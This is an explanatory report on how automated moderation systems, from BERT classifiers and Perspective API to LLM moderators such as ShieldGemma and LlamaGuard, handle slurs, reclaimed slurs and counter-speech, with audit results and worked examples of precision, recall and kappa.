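| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The strong penalty reduced false positives as much as deletion did, with a smaller loss of accuracy on hate speech. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the small differences in F1 may be due to chance.

The study also shows that a classifier can have the Scunthorpe problem. Before the correction, the 20 words with the most influence on the hate score included "nihon" (a Japanese name for Japan), "niro" and "nitrous". All three begin with the same two letters as the n-word. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the model had probably learned to react to a piece they shared.

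Those words dropped out of the top 20 after the correction, but slurs did not. Three of the four most influential words were now slurs for Black or gay people. The researchers had not penalised slurs, which are usually much better evidence of hatred than group names. The correction therefore did nothing specific to help people who quote or reclaim slurs.

### HateCheck

An average score doesn't show whether a classifier can separate these uses. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck* to test each use separately. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations, most of which monitor online hate, they wrote 29 sets of short English sentences, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Many of the harmless sentences resemble hateful ones, so a classifier that relies on one word will confuse them. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers removed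 any that were unclear, leaving 3,728.

They tested two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the other on a collection by Founta and colleagues. They also tested two commercial systems, Perspective's "identity attack" score and SiftNinja. The table shows each system's percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
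|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | 144 | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| Homonyms of slurs | 30 | 67 | 70 | 63 | 33 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 173 | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Harmless profanity | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

All four systems handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, so they didn't react to every rude word. But they flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. Perspective, for example, flagged 72% of the reclaimed uses and 66% of the hateful ones. The two tests don't use the same set of slurs, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that any system could distinguish hateful uses from reclaimed ones.

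Results for individual words depended on the training data. The BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset correctly classified 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word with the "-a" spelling as non-hateful, while the other three systems got none right. That spelling is common in the Davidson tweets, and annotators often labelled it offensive but not hateful. The same model misclassified every reclaimed use of the f-word as hateful, so it had apparently learned a different rule for each word rather than a general rule about reclamation.

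Language models now do far better. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese companies in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences they classified correctly, was between 95% and 97%, while Perspective's works out at 69% in the original study. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the least accurate of the four, correctly classified as harmless 84% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

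Some of the remaining errors involve single words. Of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged, 8 contained reclaimed slurs. Another model, Hy4 Preview, classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. When only the name of the group changed, Hy4 Preview gave inconsistent verdicts on 10.5% of the hateful sentences, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax. The gap for women remained even when the prompt included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which covers sex.

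The BERT model trained on labels from Davidson and colleagues' annotators got only 35% of HateCheck's sentences about women right, compared with about 70% for each of the other groups. This gap may partly reflect what people have long considered hateful, as the annotators tended to label sexist insults offensive rather than hateful.

HateCheck is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that a model has none. Its sentences average about nine words and have clear answers, unlike many real posts. They have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit focused on reclaimed slurs, found that systems which recognised a reclaimed use still tended to rate it as hateful. There is less evidence for languages other than English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits the tests for homonyms and reclaimed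 slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

### Twitch's AutoMod

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how a platform's whole system behaves, which invented sentences can't show. The system was AutoMod, the machine-learning tool that streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch can use to filter viewers' chat messages. The researchers used a chatbot to send more than 107,000 comments to their own channels, which only they could see. A second bot recorded the messages that appeared, and a third recorded what AutoMod held back and why. The researchers switched on all of AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs, mostly at the strictest setting.

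The comments came from four collections. SBIC contains real posts, and the researchers counted a post as hateful only if all its annotators considered it offensive. DynaHate consists of sentences designed to fool classifiers. ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus focus on hatred expressed indirectly, and a language model generated ToxiGen's sentences.

| Collection | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
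|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 94% | 3% |
| Overall | 78% | 16% |

About 90% of the messages that Twitch's AutoMod missed contained no profanity. To test the effect of a slur, the researchers took 110 of the offensive posts it had missed and replaced the name of the group with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. It was right to block the new versions, which were even more hateful, but it had let the same hostility through when the posts used a neutral name.

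The researchers also asked GPT-4o to use 20 sensitive expressions, none of them slurs, in educational or empowering statements. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The rate for harmless messages in general is much lower, because these statements were chosen for their sensitive vocabulary. Twitch's rules allow empowering uses of words that might otherwise break them, if the intent is clear. Yet AutoMod blocked "All LGBTQ people should live freely" and allowed a hateful message saying trans students should be taught separately because they disgusted the writer.

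AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the researchers sent them on their own or mixed them with 100 harmless ones. It is less clear how much of the reliance on slurs came from the trained model, because some messages, most of them containing specific slurs, disappeared before AutoMod processed them. The researchers suspect that Twitch uses a separate word list at that stage.

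### Five commercial moderation services

Many smaller sites buy moderation from a technology company instead of building their own. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table compares ToxiGen, where most of the hatred is indirect, with HateXplain, a collection of short, mostly explicit posts.

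| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

OpenAI's published miss rate for hate on ToxiGen may be too low, because the accuracy published with it implies about 54%. Even so, every service missed more hate on ToxiGen than on HateXplain and wrongly flagged more text on HateXplain, as one would expect from systems that react strongly to explicit words. Some of the errors depend on the threshold. Perspective ranked ToxiGen's sentences fairly well but scored most of the hateful ones below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more.

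To find which words caused the errors, the researchers blanked out parts of misclassified sentences and measured how the scores changed. "Gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" often pushed harmless sentences over the threshold, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful ones pass. They then examined about 2,000 errors by hand. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6–27% of the false positives, depending on the service, and slurs for 5–23%. Posts arguing against hate accounted for 6–9%.

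The test data can hide this weakness. Hartmann and colleagues picked out HateXplain sentences with neutral names for marginalised groups and found that 85% were labelled "hateful". A classifier that flagged all of them would be right 85% of the time, and its developers might take that as evidence that it understood the sentences.

### When a slur is good evidence

A defender of these systems could reply that slurs usually signal contempt, so a classifier that ignored them would lose useful information. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) points out that even a plain word list can be precise if narrow enough. Davidson and colleagues found that tweets containing several racist or homophobic slurs were among the easiest to identify as hate speech, and recommended short lists of reliable words over long ones.

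How useful the information is depends on where people are writing. Suppose a classifier has learned log-odds of 2.2 for a slur, and three forums use the word differently:

| Forum | Hateful share of posts with the slur | Correct log-odds | Error in the learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile message board | 95% | 2.9 | 0.7 too low |
| General discussion | 50% | 0 | 2.2 too high |
| Support group for the people it targets | 10% | −2.2 | 4.4 too high |

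The shortcut works well on the hostile board, much as a crude word list would on 4chan. In the support group, the rest of an average post must provide 4.4 of contrary evidence for the classifier to reach the right estimate.

Trained classifiers can also miss hatred that contains no slurs. If a model has learned that hateful posts usually contain certain words, their absence counts as evidence that a post is harmless. One tweet in Davidson and colleagues' collection used no slur but said that people who weren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants had no right to be alive in the United States. The classifier labelled it neither hateful nor offensive.

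An operator can check for the shortcut by having people label real posts that contain a slur, then comparing how often the classifier flags the hateful and the harmless ones. If it flags the harmless posts at least as often as the hateful ones, it is no better than a word list at telling them apart. All four of the original systems did this with reclaimed slurs on HateCheck. More training examples of quotation, reclamation and counter-speech might help, though they could introduce new shortcuts if they all came from one campaign or forum.

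## Large language models as moderators

When a trained classifier wrongly removes posts that quote a slur, its developers have to find new training examples and retrain it. An operator using a large language model can instead add a sentence to the policy prompt, such as "Allow posts that quote a slur in order to condemn it." However, the model may not apply that sentence correctly.

### Rules as input

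*Policy Over Purpose* describes how this works in ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google. The operator gives it a post and a written rule, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. The model calculates a score for each word that could come next, and the system uses only the scores for "Yes" and "No". If these are a and b, the standard conversion is:

probability of a violation = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

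With a = 1 and b = 0, the probability is about 73%. Rewriting the rule changes a and b without changing the model, whereas a fixed classifier does not take the rule as input.

Some moderation systems are language models but still apply a fixed policy. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned its categories of harm in training and answers only yes or no. An operator can't edit its rules or find out which category a post fell into.

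Researcher Simon Karg's website *Would it stay up?* shows both the appeal and the weakness of policy prompts. It uses CoPE, the small moderation model, to judge the same statement against 29 versions of nine platforms' hate-speech rules. Since the model and the statement stay the same, a different verdict normally comes from the change in the rule.

CoPE makes more mistakes when a rule is short and broad. Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds including immigration status. Under this rule, CoPE flagged a statement criticising immigration policy, which Karg had written as an example of acceptable speech. A trained human moderator would probably know that criticising a policy doesn't demean immigrants, but the operator may have to spell this out for a model. Karg also found that asking CoPE about two possible penalties at once changed its answers,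 so the site asks about each separately.

### The closure of Perspective API

Many sites will soon have to replace their old classifier because Google's Jigsaw unit will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and a fall in demand for a standalone tool.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment sections. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also found 241 research papers that used or studied it. They have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still examine them after Perspective's closure.

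Perspective scores a short text on its own, whereas an operator can also give a language model the whole thread and the forum's rules. But a model rented from another company can change without notice. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When researchers rescored one well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. An operator should therefore ask whether it can keep using one version of a model, and repeat its own tests whenever the version changes.

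### Eight systems and 300 posts

In November 2026, Chance and Chang published *Policy Over Purpose*, which tests whether newer systems handle reclaimed slurs better than Perspective. They used the 300 posts from the IYKYK study, labelled by members of communities that have reclaimed the n-word, f-word or b-word. They treated the majority answer as correct, and grouped pride and insular reclamation as "reclaimed" and all other uses as "derogatory". About 59% of the posts were labelled "reclaimed".

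The systems produce different kinds of output, so the researchers had to convert some of them into these two labels:

| System | Output | Counted as derogatory if |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat (general language models) | a label with an explanation | the label is "derogatory" |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | a label with an explanation, and scores for hate and harassment | the label is "derogatory" |
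| Google's ShieldGemma | the probability that the post breaks a written rule | the probability is above 0.5 |
| Meta's LlamaGuard 3 | "safe" or "unsafe", with a category of harm | the answer is "unsafe" |
| WildGuard | whether a request is harmful | the answer is "yes" |
| Perspective API, for comparison | an "identity attack" score | the score is above 0.7 |

They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

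κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose annotators label 59 of 100 posts as reclaimed, a model labels 50 as reclaimed, and they agree on 55 posts. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.59 × 0.50 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 50% of posts. Kappa is therefore (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10. A negative kappa means agreement was worse than chance.

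Across all the posts, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, almost every score was negative, and the highest was Llama 3's 0.04. As a group, the systems built for moderation did no better than the general models.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, much as a word list containing the three slurs would have done. However, WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to check what people ask chatbots to do, so it is hard to interpret a "harmful request" label on a post that makes no request.

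LlamaGuard 3 has a suitable written policy but didn't follow it well. Its hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which shouldn't include friendly, reclaimed uses of a slur. But when the model flagged posts, it nearly always labeled them as hate, whether annotators had judged the slur reclaimed or derogatory.

### What happened when the prompt defined reclamation

Chance and Chang also tested a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, were right more often than that.

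The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the targeted group. The annotators had made that assumption when they labelled the posts, but the short prompt didn't mention it. Some of the models' apparent errors with the short prompt may therefore have come from the missing assumption, and adding it may have improved the results as much as adding the definitions did.

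For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a statement to the hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The table shows how the statement changed the average probability of a violation.

| | Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

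The model became more lenient towards both kinds of post. Reclaimed posts benefited more on average, but the difference was tiny for the n-word, and derogatory posts benefited more for the b-word. Since most of the posts were reclaimed, general leniency was enough to raise the score. A system that labelled everything "reclaimed" would have had 59% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's improved score. An operator who made the same edit would restore some wrongly removed posts but also let more abuse through.

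The longer prompt also changed how the models explained their verdicts. With the short prompt, they sometimes cited details in a post, such as laughing emojis, but with the longer one they mostly repeated words from its definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". Even "reclamatory", a word from the prompt, was among the most characteristic terms in explanations of derogatory verdicts. So an explanation that repeats the definitions is weak evidence that the model applied them well.

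The low kappas partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since IYKYK's annotators also often disagreed with one another. The models were also old by the time the audit appeared. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024.

### Newer models

The models tested on HateCheck in September 2026 did far better, but the test sentences were short and had clear answers. The English winner of the MultiPRIDE competition also used a newer model and still had difficulty with reclaimed slurs in real posts.

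In *From Specialization to Generalization* (August 2026), Edman, Dementieva and Fraser trained a small language model on about 650,000 examples from 36 English collections, most of them hate-speech or toxicity datasets. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which received instructions but no extra training. The trained model averaged 70.3 across 17 tasks, including two that involved rewriting text or marking its toxic parts, while GPT-5-mini averaged 55.3. GPT-5-mini scored higher on three of the tasks.

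The comparison favours the trained model, because it had learned from the collections' own labels how their annotators applied the categories. The basic prompt only asked whether a text belonged in a category such as "hateful", without defining it. GPT-5-mini was also a small model from 2025, and it might have done better with a full policy. But the results suggest that an operator with thousands of good labels shouldn't discard them in favour of a one-line prompt.

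Telling a model who wrote a post can also introduce errors. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity could change a language model's verdict, more often for some ethnicities than others. Larger models were less affected. An operator that gives its model information about the writer to help it recognise reclaimed uses should therefore test whether that information also changes verdicts it shouldn't affect.

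### Different verdicts on the same sentence

Moderation systems can also disagree with one another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They used 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, according to The University Network's *Divergence in AI Models’ Hate Speech Detection Revealed in New Study*. The sentences named the groups with both neutral terms and slurs.

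The seven systems often gave different verdicts on the same text. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, such as the test sentence "All [slur] are great people", while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment.

On Jeshion's theory, the stricter systems were right about that sentence, because praise doesn't cancel a slur's contempt. But the same strictness could also lead a system to remove reclaimed uses, which are often positive too. The study shows that the systems differ in strictness, but not which level of strictness is best. The researchers were still comparing the systems' decisions with human judgements when the school described the results.

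Because of this disagreement, a site's choice of supplier can determine whether a user's post stays up, even if the site's published rules don't change. A site could reduce this risk by testing several systems on a few hundred of its own labelled posts before choosing one.

### Meta's second opinion

Meta has used language models to check its older systems. In the monkey-emoji case, it told the Oversight Board that the models provide a "second opinion" on enforcement decisions, mainly for content already flagged for removal.

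The invented filter catches 600 of 1,000 hateful posts and wrongly flags 1,980 harmless ones. Suppose a language model rechecks all 2,580 flagged posts and clears 80% of the harmless ones, but mistakenly clears 5% of the hateful ones.

| | Filter alone | With a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 600 | 570 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,980 | 396 |
| Precision | 23% | 59% |
| Recall | 60% | 57% |

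The 400 hateful posts that the filter missed never reach the language model. Recall therefore can't rise, however good the model is, because the new recall is the old recall multiplied by the share of correct flags that the model upholds. The classifier hadn't marked either of the two monkey-emoji posts for removal, so the language model would have had no chance to catch them.

A second opinion from a language model is better suited to catching mistakes like Meta's removal of the five posts with reclaimed slurs. It might not have saved the Kenyan comment containing "tugeges", because Meta's list still defined the word as an insult for Kikuyu people, and a model relying on that definition could easily have classified the comment as a violation too.

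Meta's March 2026 plan goes further, since the new systems would find violations as well as recheck them. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta was testing tools built on large language models. Meta said its new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and could adapt to regional code words and emoji meanings. It promised to deploy them only after they consistently outperformed its existing methods.

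The early results in Meta's announcement covered scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but not slurs. The systems found twice as much prohibited solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) hoped the change would reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages with little training data. But they also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results. In October the Board began a study of language-model moderation, which it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system.

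### Combining a vocabulary with a language model

A language model may interpret the rest of a sentence correctly but fail to recognise a rare slur in it, and a vocabulary can fill that gap. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with vocabularies for English, French and Greek.

They collected terms that Wiktionary marks with labels such as "derogatory" and kept those that demean a group. This gave them 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless meanings and names the trait it targets. The Greek word for "sister", for example, is also a slur for gay men.

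The system checks each post in two ways:

1. It reduces the words in the post to their dictionary forms and looks for matches in the vocabulary. For each match, a language model reads the post and the term's description, then decides whether the writer used the offensive meaning.
2. A language model reads the post without the vocabulary and decides whether it attacks anyone because of their identity.

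If either check finds hate speech, the system flags the post and explains why. The first check resembles a word list followed by a review of each match, and the second can find hatred expressed in ordinary words.

The researchers tested the system on 1,600 tweets, each labelled by three volunteers from organisations concerned with online safety and related issues. They used either Claude Sonnet 3.7 or small models based on Llama. In the table, which gives percentages, "alone" means the second check only, and "both" means the whole system.

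| | Precision, alone | Precision, both | Recall, alone | Recall, both | F1, alone | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, English | 93 | 92 | 76 | 89 | 84 | 90 |
| Claude, French | 96 | 96 | 86 | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Claude, Greek | 76 | 75 | 87 | 92 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama, English | 87 | 82 | 78 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Llama, French | 93 | 92 | 53 | 73 | 67 | 81 |
| Llama, Greek | 85 | 82 | 75 | 86 | 80 | 84 |

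The vocabulary mainly improved recall. This was likely because a post was flagged when either check found something, so an extra check could add flags but never remove them. Precision fell slightly in most cases, and for the English Llama model this cancelled out the gain. The vocabulary check alone found only 29–36% of the hateful tweets, so it can't replace the second check.

Some of the improvement could have come from asking the model to check twice. The researchers partly tested this by having the second check also look for derogatory terms. That helped slightly, but less than the full system did, so the vocabulary probably contributed something.

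The test set had roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, so measured precision was much higher than it would be on a real platform. Assuming half of the English tweets were hateful, Claude with both checks wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. At the 0.29% rate of hate in the Twitter audit, about 3% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. The system would therefore be safer for choosing posts for human review than for removing posts automatically.

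Liartis and colleagues argue that the vocabulary also makes the system better at recognising rare and newly emerging insults. This is plausible for rare insults, but the test used tweets from existing collections, with the Greek ones taken from a 2020 competition, so it provides little evidence about new insults. Wiktionary's volunteers keep adding terms, but the system gets them only when its operator updates its copy. Wiktionary's coverage is also uneven, as the German study of derogatory compounds found. When an insult is missing from the vocabulary, the system relies on the language model alone.

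An outdated entry should do less damage here than on an ordinary word list, because the model can consider a word's harmless meaning if the description includes it. Meta, for example, could have added the broader meaning of "tugeges" to its definition without deleting the entry. But somebody has to notice that the meaning has changed and update the description. Claude wrote the descriptions in this study, and legal experts checked all the Greek entries but only a tenth of the English and French ones. They were satisfied with over 90% of that sample, which could still leave a few hundred English entries needing at least small corrections.
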